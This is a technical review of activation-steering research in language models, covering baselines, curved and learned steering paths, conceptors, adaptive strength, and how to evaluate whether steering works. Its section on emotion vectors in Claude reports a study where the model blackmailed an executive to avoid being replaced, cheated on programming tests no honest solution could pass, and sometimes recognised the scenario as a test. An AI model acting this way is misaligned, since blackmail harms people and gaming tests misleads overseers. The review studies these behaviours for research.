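Other studies use a different baseline. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method for contrasts such as female and male that subtracts the average over neutral prompts, which aren't strongly associated with either. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) covers the case where there is no matched opposite, and one subtracts the average of the full dataset, target examples included. This may look like a mistake, but it doesn't change the direction. If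 a share $p$ of the examples have the property, with average $\mu_+$, and the rest have average $\mu_-$, then

$$\mu_+ - \big(p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-\big) = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The vector is only shorter, and a higher strength makes up for that.

A baseline does more harm when its topics differ from the target's. Xenos and colleagues tested this with ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2. They sorted the texts into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. They made centred vectors from each dataset.

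The skewed dataset reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the over-represented topic, so that direction accounted for 72 per cent of the vector's squared length. The derivation of mean-centring assumes that everything except the feature averages out. The skewed dataset violates that assumption, and collecting more examples with the same imbalance would not help.

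When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic's direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583. But this requires knowing which topic is the problem. They also tried a method that needs only the concept labels. For a target class $t$, it computes

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{other}}$$

where $S_t$ measures how far the target's activations spread from the common centre in each direction, $\bar{S}_{\text{other}}$ is the average of the same measure over the other classes, and $r$ is a weight. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are directions in which the target spreads more than the other classes do, and the method discards the part of the steering vector outside them. On the skewed dataset it scored 0.543, and the vector's cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.071.

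## Choosing the path and strength of a push

A steering vector that points in the right direction can still fail if the push has the wrong strength or follows the wrong path.

A push that is too weak may have no visible effect. In GPT-2 small, turning an early activation in a random direction barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. For an activation with a typical length of 56, that means adding a perpendicular vector about 47 long. A vector along a real feature can probably be shorter, but it may still have to cross some threshold.

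A push that is too strong drowns out the prompt. Suppose two unrelated activations have length 100 and are at right angles, and we add the same vector of length $s$, at right angles to both. The cosine between the results is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 100^2}$$

This is 0.2 for $s=50$, 0.5 for $s=100$ and 0.9 for $s=300$. The next layer's input depends mostly on the activation's direction, so at $s=300$ it is almost the same for both prompts. Ordinary text also rarely produces such activations, so later layers have had little training on them.

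Even a push of the right size can go wrong if the concept lies on a curve. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Friday are three steps apart by the shorter way round, or 154 degrees. The straight line between them passes within $\cos(77°) = 0.22$ of the centre, where no weekday lies. That distance is 0.62 for days two steps apart and 0.90 for neighbouring days, so shorter moves stay closer to the circle and do much less damage.

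A simple readout could score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's direction. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Friday, Saturday and Sunday score highest, at 0.20 each. At the same angle on the circle, they would each score 0.90. An unrelated word with a constant score of 0.5 would outscore every day along the middle half of the line, but nowhere on the circle.

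### Following the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Their four tasks were simple additions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with weekdays, months, letters or ages as the answers. They fitted each curve as follows:

1. Run all the prompts, save the last token's activation at layer 28, and keep its 64 leading principal components.
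2. Average the activations that share a correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
3. Draw a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. For weekdays and months, join its ends.
4. To steer, replace the 64 components with those of a point on the curve, and leave the rest of the activation alone.

For each pair of answers, they tried 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the same two averages. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one answer to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which they call teleportation. Near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer, as in the circle example.

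To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. For each steered output $p$ they found the nearest point $q$ on that curve, using the distance

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

and added up the distances along the path. Lower totals mean that the outputs look more like ones the model produces without steering.

| Task | Prompts | Straight path | Curved path |
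|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, choosing a path through ordinary outputs and using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was much looser for ages, with 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

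The method also works in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the cells of a five-by-five grid and gave the model long random walks across it. They then fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted row but barely changed the column, and moving along the other did the opposite. The prompt alone determined this layout, so a curve doesn't have to come from a familiar sequence such as the calendar.

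This is good evidence that the route matters, but the straight and curved paths start and end at the same points, so the curve doesn't help someone who only wants to turn Monday into Friday. It is useful for stopping partway or changing a quantity gradually. Layer 28 is also close to the output, where activations may already be arranged by the answer the model is about to give. The same experiment at an early layer would show whether the curve matters for more than the final choice of word.

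### Steering an estimate without widening it

Intermediate values matter more for a continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay along a curve.

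Sarfati and colleagues then took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to raise the model's estimate to 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 moved the mean but made the predictions much more spread out. Following a curve through the average activations moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

The model could in principle have stored the mean along a straight line. The log-probability of a number $x$ is

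$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu x}{\sigma^2} + \text{a term without } x$$

Softmax ignores the last term, so raising $\mu$ changes the scores linearly. If the activations had followed the same pattern, a fixed vector could have moved the mean without changing the spread. An even mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 would instead have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2+200^2}$, or about 224. The growth in spread is therefore a finding about this model that one couldn't have predicted from the task alone.

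A second version used linear classifiers trained to recognise each mean. Steering along a smoothly changing combination of their weights also preserved the spread, but only between about 300 and 500. The curves for the mean and the standard deviation don't simply add up, so changing both at once would require averages for many combinations of the two.

An independent replication in the same model reproduced the main result for both versions. It did not reproduce how closely interpolated classifier weights matched trained ones, even with the original code, but that discrepancy doesn't affect the curve through the averages.

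### Finding a path without labels

Fitting a curve through averages requires knowing each prompt's answer and whether the answers form a line or a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, avoid both requirements by looking for the path that changes the output as little as possible on the way. Let $J$ be the derivative of the square roots of the output probabilities with respect to the activation. A small step $\Delta$ then has length

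$$\sqrt{\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 + \epsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is small. A step that leaves the output alone costs almost nothing, and one that changes it abruptly costs a lot. An optimiser moves 50 points between the two ends until the total length is as small as possible.

Computing $J$ through the last layers takes about three GPU-minutes per path. Oozeer and colleagues therefore trained a small network to place activations close together when their output probabilities are similar, and used its derivative in place of $J$. Once the network was trained on roughly 1,000 activations per task, each path took about 30 seconds. On the weekday task, the two methods' paths differed by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between the endpoints. The faster method still needs a list of the possible answer tokens, but no labels for individual prompts.

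They compared it with straight lines and labelled curves on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns of figures measure distance from ordinary outputs, so lower is better. The last two give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Straight | Labelled curve | Learned distance | Target, straight or labelled curve | Target, learned distance |
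|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned distance did best on weekdays and months and worst on letters and ages. It reached the target more reliably on all four tasks, but part of that advantage comes not from the path but from replacing all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the other two methods replaced only 64 principal components. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their networks to the same 64 components, steering had almost no effect in any of the 22 versions they tried, all on weekdays or months. They leave the obvious control, a straight line through all 4,096 coordinates, to future work.

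The labelled curve also has no consistent advantage over the straight line in the table, which complicates Wurgaft and colleagues' result. This isn't a clean failure to replicate, because neither path steered the model properly on weekdays. The most likely next token was a weekday at only about 4 per cent of the points on either path. Still, the benefit of a curve seems to depend on details such as the model version and prompt wording.

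### Learning a push that changes on the way

*Beyond Steering Vector*, by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), replaces the fixed vector with a network that computes a new push at each step. The network receives the current activation $h_k$, the time $t_k$ and a description of the concept $c$ in plain English, and the activation moves by

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v(h_k, t_k, c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, usually three, and $T$ sets the overall strength. If $v$ always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary addition. Because $v$ depends on the activation, the path can bend, and different tokens can receive different pushes.

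On AxBench, a language model rates each text on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2. On concepts absent from training, the method scored 1.015 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the method scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. The lead in the larger model is small, given that the 95 per cent interval for the method's score in the smaller model was about 0.05 either way.

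Difference-of-averages vectors did far worse, at 0.178 and 0.322, although those figures are for concepts that were in the training data. Most of the improvement doesn't seem to require a curved path, since a version with a single step still scored 0.837 in the smaller model. Three steps raised the score to 1.015, and ten made almost no further difference. Most of the gain probably comes from training on many examples and adapting the push to each token.

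The network takes considerable resources to train. Jin and colleagues used about 16,000 concepts, and their network for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma has 98 million parameters, nearly as many as GPT-2 small. It also slows generation, and every new model needs its own network.

### Regions as targets

A conceptor, which Postmus and Abreu used for the task experiments in GPT-J, describes where a task's activations lie by an ellipsoid. With the activations as the rows of $X$, it is the matrix

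$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{X^\top X}{n}$$

and steering replaces $h$ with $\beta C h$. A principal direction in which the activations have a mean square of $\lambda$ keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha^{-2})$ of its length. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value that usually worked best, a direction with $\lambda = 900$ keeps 90 per cent and one with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 1 per cent. The number $\beta$ then rescales the result.

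Conceptors also beat addition on all six tasks in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and one can combine them. If two conceptors keep shares $c_1$ and $c_2$ of the same direction, their combination keeps

$$\frac{1}{1/c_1 + 1/c_2 - 1}$$

This is 0.82 if both keep 0.9, but only 0.10 if one keeps 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the combination mainly keeps directions that both tasks use. On three combined tasks in GPT-J, such as translating a word into French and giving its opposite, combining tasks this way worked better than averaging two steering vectors.

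A conceptor for GPT-2 small would be a 768 by 768 matrix, about 2.4 megabytes. One can multiply it into the next layer's weights so that it adds no running time. It needs more examples than an average does, and it has a second setting to tune. It only rescales directions already in the activation, so it can't supply one that is missing.

Shafran and colleagues steer towards the centre $\mu$ of one of the regions they found in Gemma and Llama:

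$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

This limits the push automatically, because the result always lies between the original activation and the centre. It also leaves the offset $b$ unchanged, so mean-centring is unnecessary. If $x = b + r$ and $\mu = b + f$, the result is $b + (1-\alpha)r + \alpha f$. The path is still straight, and at $\alpha = 1$ the centre replaces the original activation entirely.

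Steering with region centres worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features in most of Shafran and colleagues' settings, typically with about twice the score for coherence and fit to the concept. But sparse autoencoder features are a weak baseline. In the AxBench results that Jin and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B, they score 0.151, while prompting scores 0.731. Finding the regions also takes far more data than computing an average, which is hard to justify for one concept but more reasonable for a library of thousands.

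### A different strength for each activation

A fixed strength can be too weak for one token and too strong for the next. Finlayson and colleagues therefore choose the strength separately for each activation, using the basins they found in Llama 3.1 8B. They made an English-to-Chinese vector from the difference between average activations on the two Wikipedias at layer 16, then did the following for each token:

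1. Measure the stretching around a circle through the activation, as in their earlier tests, but turn the activation in the direction of the vector.
2. Find the low-stretch basin that contains the original activation.
3. Look for another basin in the steering direction, up to a maximum strength, and push the activation to its lowest point.
4. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, leave the activation alone, because the text is usually Chinese already.
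5. If there is no second basin at all, use the best fixed strength. This happened less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

They tested the method on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table gives the share of most likely next tokens that were in Chinese or clearly in another language. The rest were punctuation and other neutral tokens.

| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web | Chinese, web |
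|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector as computed | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Chosen by basin | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best for each token, in hindsight | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

On the web pages, using the basins gave 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese ones than the best fixed strength, changes of 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the source of the text used to tune the fixed strength, the improvements were only 0.6 and 1.0 points. Tuning the fixed strength alone had already cut non-Chinese tokens on the web pages by 10.6 points, far more than the basins did afterwards.

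The larger gain on unfamiliar text is encouraging, because a tuned strength is most likely to be wrong there. But the test counts any Chinese token as a success, even if it makes no sense in context. Tracing the circle also takes computing time. Trying 50 angles and running each through four of Llama's 32 layers would add the equivalent of about six full runs of the model for every token.

Basins might also reduce the number of tokens that need a push. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues pushed only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later tokens fell into the same basin without further pushes. This is only one example, but a strong push at the right token may sometimes replace weaker pushes at every token.

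### When the extra geometry is worth fitting

For many purposes, a centred vector with a well-tuned strength is enough. In GPT-J, adding such a vector capitalised words almost as reliably as using a conceptor. Steering along a curve has shown the clearest gains for weekdays, months and numbers, which have a known order and appear directly as the model's next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown similar gains for less tidy concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

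There is even less evidence for GPT-2. The steering experiments with curves, flows, region centres and basins used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and those with conceptors used GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. GPT-2 small does represent the weekdays in a ring, but that doesn't show whether following the ring would steer the model better than a straight line.

A reasonable order of work is:

1. Tune the strength of a centred vector on one set of prompts and test it on another. If the goal is only to switch a property on or off and this works, stop there.
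2. If intermediate values matter, try ten points along the straight line and look at the probabilities of all the values. Keep the line if the values appear in order and the predictions don't spread out.
3. If they don't, check that the concept really bends. On a perfect weekday circle, Tuesday lies 0.38 of the radius away from the line between Monday and Wednesday. Compute each average twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and fit a curve only if the bend is clearly larger than the difference between the halves.
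4. If the values have no known order, try a learned distance, starting with concepts that have only a few possible answers.
5. Before building adaptive strength, find the best strength for each of a few hundred prompts in hindsight. If that barely beats the best fixed strength, no method of choosing the strength can help much.
6. Consider a learned flow only when there are many concepts to steer and enough examples to train on, and compare it with a plain request in the prompt.

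A push that is too strong usually has recognisable symptoms. The text repeats itself, or uses words from the target concept without following the instruction. Unrelated prompts get the same continuation, and the average cosine similarity between their activations is much higher than without the push. The steered activations have larger norms than almost any that ordinary text produces at that layer. For ordered concepts, the probabilities flatten or unrelated tokens rise to the top.

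The simplest check is to halve the strength. If the text recovers and the concept remains, the push was too strong. If the concept disappears before the text recovers, no fixed strength will work for that vector at that layer, and it makes more sense to change the layer, the tokens that receive the push, or the path.

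## Checking whether the control worked

A steering vector can look convincing on the prompts that someone used to tune it and still fail on others. A fair evaluation needs new prompts, which played no part in making the vector or in choosing its layer and strength. At several strengths, including zero and a few negative ones, it should measure:

- how often the target behaviour appears, prompt by prompt as well as on average
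- how fluent the text is, according to a reader or its perplexity under another model
- how well the model still does on unrelated questions and text

Three comparisons help to interpret the results. Adding a random vector of equal length shows what any push of that size would do. Adding the bare offset, scaled to the same length, shows whether the shared average could explain the effect. Putting a plain instruction in the prompt shows whether steering was necessary. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so its nearest equivalent is an opening line such as "The following is a fantasy story".

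The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Each is the percentage of 20 continuations that a reader would class as fantasy.

| Story opening | No steering | Steering vector | Random vector | Bare offset | Opening line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship at night | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| A walk in a forest | 20 | 85 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| An old house | 15 | 75 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| A letter from a king | 55 | 90 | 50 | 45 | 75 |
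| A dragon in a cave | 80 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 90 |
| A wizard's lesson | 75 | 55 | 75 | 65 | 85 |
| A football match | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| A court case | 15 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| **Average** | **35** | **60** | **35** | **30** | **60** |
| **Openings that moved the wrong way** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **0 of 8** |

The steering vector raises the average rate of fantasy from 35 to 60 per cent, while the random vector leaves it unchanged. But the steering vector makes fantasy less common for three openings, two of which usually led to fantasy without it. The opening line reaches the same average without lowering the rate for any of the openings.

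This table would also include too few continuations to support a firm conclusion. With 20 per opening, the fall from 80 to 60 per cent is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the football result depends on a single continuation. With 200 per opening, the same 20-point fall would be about 4.5 standard errors.

### Harder controls than a random vector

A uniformly random vector is a weak control, as Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering vector with three kinds of control: uniformly random directions, random mixtures of the eight leading principal components, and vectors made from the same training pairs with shuffled signs,

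$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is 1 or −1 at random.

The shuffled vector seems the best of the three because it keeps everything except the labels, but it can still contain a lot of the original vector. Suppose each difference is $d_i = v + e_i$, where the noise $e_i$ is as long as $v$. The random signs rarely cancel exactly, and what remains of $v$ is typically as long as what remains of the noise. Scaled back to full length, the control has a cosine of about 0.7 or −0.7 with $v$. If such a control steers the model, that is only weak evidence against the original vector, so it's worth reporting the cosine too.

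### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave the first broad warning about reliability. They tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and attitudes, such as sycophancy, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each set, they made a difference-of-averages vector from 40 per cent of the questions, tuned on 10 per cent, and tested on the rest.

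They measured the model's score for the answer that shows the trait minus its score for the other answer. This requires no generated text, so it avoids the sampling noise in the fantasy example. They repeated the measurement at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the answer that shows the trait. On several of the sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

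The answer letters were part of the reason. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B showed the trait, so the vector shouldn't have favoured either letter. Yet some vectors worked much better when A showed the trait, and others when B did. Balancing the examples can stop a vector from pointing towards one letter on average, but it can't make the model equally easy to push towards both.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found an extreme case in which the effect of steering depended on the answer format. Compared with random vectors of the same length, the average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original format and 0.00 when the letters were reversed. It was about 5 again with two other formats. The vector may have promoted both a meaning and a letter, and these two effects would have cancelled when reversing the letters set them against each other.

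Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Sets that were easy to steer usually remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The same sets also tended to be easy in both models (a correlation of 0.77), so difficulty seems to depend mostly on the behaviour or its examples. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people often want to use steering where the model doesn't already behave as they wish.

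Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 sets with the same Llama model. Averaged over the sets, steering helped, but it moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, ranging from 3 per cent in the best set to 50 per cent in the worst. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly better.

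Both studies used fairly old models and single-token answers. A vector that fails to change an answer from "A" to "B" might still change the tone of a paragraph.

### Can the training examples predict success?

Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the individual differences $d_i$ pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the line between their averages.

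The first result is partly built into the method. Since $v$ is the average of the $d_i$,

$$\lVert v\rVert = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert d_i\rVert\cos(d_i,v)$$

If the differences point in different directions, the vector is shorter, and most of the experiments added it at a fixed multiplier of 1. Poor agreement between the differences would therefore weaken the vector's effect even if its direction were perfect. But better agreement also predicted fewer questions moving the wrong way, which a change of length can't easily explain. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of direction.

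When a steering vector works poorly, a shortage of examples usually isn't the cause. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that for most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The 150 pairs came from the same 500, which slightly inflates the similarity, but collecting more examples of the same kind probably wouldn't fix a bad vector.

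Other simple measurements have predicted the effects of steering less well. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average activation difference and steering success. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) found that individual prompts with similar difference vectors didn't need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.03). In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors from different datasets for Qwen-3.5 9B had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, yet steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

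I'd use disagreement among the examples as a reason to suspect a vector, and wouldn't take agreement as a substitute for testing it.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can outperform a random one and still be a poor way to control a model. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering with ordinary alternatives on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, using half the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to test it. Each answer's score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of its ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

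They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in text. The scores in the table are averaged over two layers of each model, except that full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, LoReFT trains small edits to the activations, and ReFT-r1 trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to steer the model.

| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUC) |
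|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | |
| LoRA | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | | 0.914 |

The linear classifier is nearly the best method for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder entries by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157. Adding a direction to the activations may therefore have little effect, even if the direction is good for detecting a concept.

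AxBench probably slightly underestimates how well difference-of-averages vectors work. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the vectors must also contain some of the difference between the two models' writing. The detection scores have a related weakness, since counting words does almost as well as reading activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark also underestimated how well sparse autoencoders can steer. When they used labelled examples to select and name the autoencoder's entries, steering came close to the LoRA result. That is a large improvement, although LoRA scored well below asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

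Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering always made the model worse at following the instruction, whichever method they used. As steering at the earlier layers got stronger, the concept first became more common and then less common.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

Many directions can pass all these tests, which complicates the usual interpretation of a vector that does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives that interpretation: if pushing along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences the behaviour.

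For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

and the two vectors steer identically. GPT-2 has an exact example in the vector with 5 in every place, which LayerNorm removes. In GPT-2 small, that vector is 139 long. If $v$ is 50 long and at right angles to it, $v$ and $v+v_0$ have a cosine of only 0.34, yet they produce the same text at any strength.

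Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this problem is widespread. They made steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to each one hardly changed the trait scores on 100 new prompts, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar trait scores, even when the vectors pointed in quite different directions.

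The experiments don't show that the outputs were the same. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the next-token scores a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 40.9. The text could have changed considerably while remaining equally formal. The estimate that most dimensions are inert is also weak, because it comes from the activations of 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions even if the model uses more.

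Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of training prompt to make steering vectors for the same behaviour. The cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well. At most one of them could be exactly the direction the model uses for the behaviour, so a vector can work without being exactly that direction.

Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model itself uses the direction to represent the concept. That stronger claim would be supported by evidence that activations move along the direction when the concept appears in ordinary text, that a shift of the size seen in such text is enough to change the behaviour, and that removing the direction weakens the behaviour.

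Newer studies give reasons for such checks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used task vectors much longer than any natural change in the activations. In Llama, the right task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and four vectors of equal length in other directions had at most 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, lower than three vectors built for comparison, which scored 0.61 to 0.67. The unsteered models adapted when the answers got new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with the labels.

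*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that a linear classifier could distinguish code steps from reasoning steps in Llama-3.1-70B almost perfectly. But the direction that best controlled the model's use of tools was nearly at right angles to the activations it acted on.

### Emotion directions in Claude

Large deployed models can respond strongly to small changes in their activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find a vector for each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text. They stress that the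 vectors represent concepts of emotions and don't show that the model feels anything.

One test put the model in charge of a fictional company's email. The test revealed to the model that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Steering strength here is a fraction of the typical activation length. Adding a vector of strength 0.05 at right angles to a typical activation turns the activation by about 3 degrees, although the effect can build up over a long text.

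| Vector | Strength −0.05 | Strength +0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, raising the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 per cent. In one example, the steered model cheated but its text showed no sign of desperation, so reading the output wouldn't have revealed the cause.

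The "angry" vector shows why one needs to measure the effect across the full range of strengths and also read the transcripts. The blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model told the entire company about the affair, which ruined its leverage. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail rate might have thought that the stronger steering improved the model's behavior.

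Adding the calm vector reduced blackmail and cheating but also made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher.

These effects are large, and they differ between emotions, so it is unlikely that adding just any vector of the same size would produce them. The main limitation is that the blackmail tests used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. The steering results might partly come from the vectors changing how often the model recognises a test.

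Magee (2026) tried a version of the study in GPT-2 small on the day it came out, in *does gpt 2 have a fear direction*. Magee wrote 40 pairs of frightening and calm situations, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop or of a meadow, and held out ten pairs for testing. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds separated them at every layer, by 1.50 to 1.86 standard deviations, with no overlap among the held-out prompts. The lack of overlap is odd, because if the scores were normally distributed, a separation of that size would put a calm prompt above a frightening one in roughly 9 to 14 per cent of comparisons. A few extreme values may have inflated the standard deviation.

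The steering mostly failed. Magee used one prompt, about reading a roommate's private messages. At a strength of 5, GPT-2's text stayed on the subject but added a romantic betrayal. At 10 it repeated "I was so confused", and at 15 "I was so angry". Negative strengths made the text completely incoherent.

The change from confusion to anger looks a little like the reversal in Claude, but Magee rightly doesn't claim it is one, since GPT-2 often repeats itself when something disturbs its activations. The obvious next test would be to try random vectors of equal length on a few dozen prompts. Magee's suggestion that small models may be too fragile to steer coherently seems too general, because centred vectors did change genre and tone in GPT-2 small, though they often made the text somewhat less coherent.

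### How much reliability each use needs

**Exploring a model** requires the least checking. A vector that works on half the prompts can still suggest what to investigate, and a failure wastes only time. Turner and colleagues' examples from GPT-2 XL are good evidence for this use, as is the emotion study, where steering led to behaviour that nobody would have looked for based on the activations alone.

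**Monitoring for a feature** doesn't require steering. Detection scores in AxBench were high, and the "desperate" vector was more active on versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues propose using such vectors to flag conversations for extra scrutiny. But the events of interest are rare. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.94, its scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, and 1 per cent of texts contain the feature. A threshold that catches 80 per cent of the texts with the feature would also flag nearly 9 per cent of the others, so only about one in twelve flagged texts would contain it. That may be good enough to choose texts for a second check, but not to block them automatically.

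**Adjusting style** requires a method that works well on average and keeps the text tolerably fluent, and someone who will notice bad results. Steering can be used for this, and tests on toxicity and genre are modest evidence that it works in GPT-2. For models that follow instructions, AxBench suggests trying a prompt first. A steering vector makes more sense when the prompt has no room for a request, or when the strength needs to be adjusted gradually.

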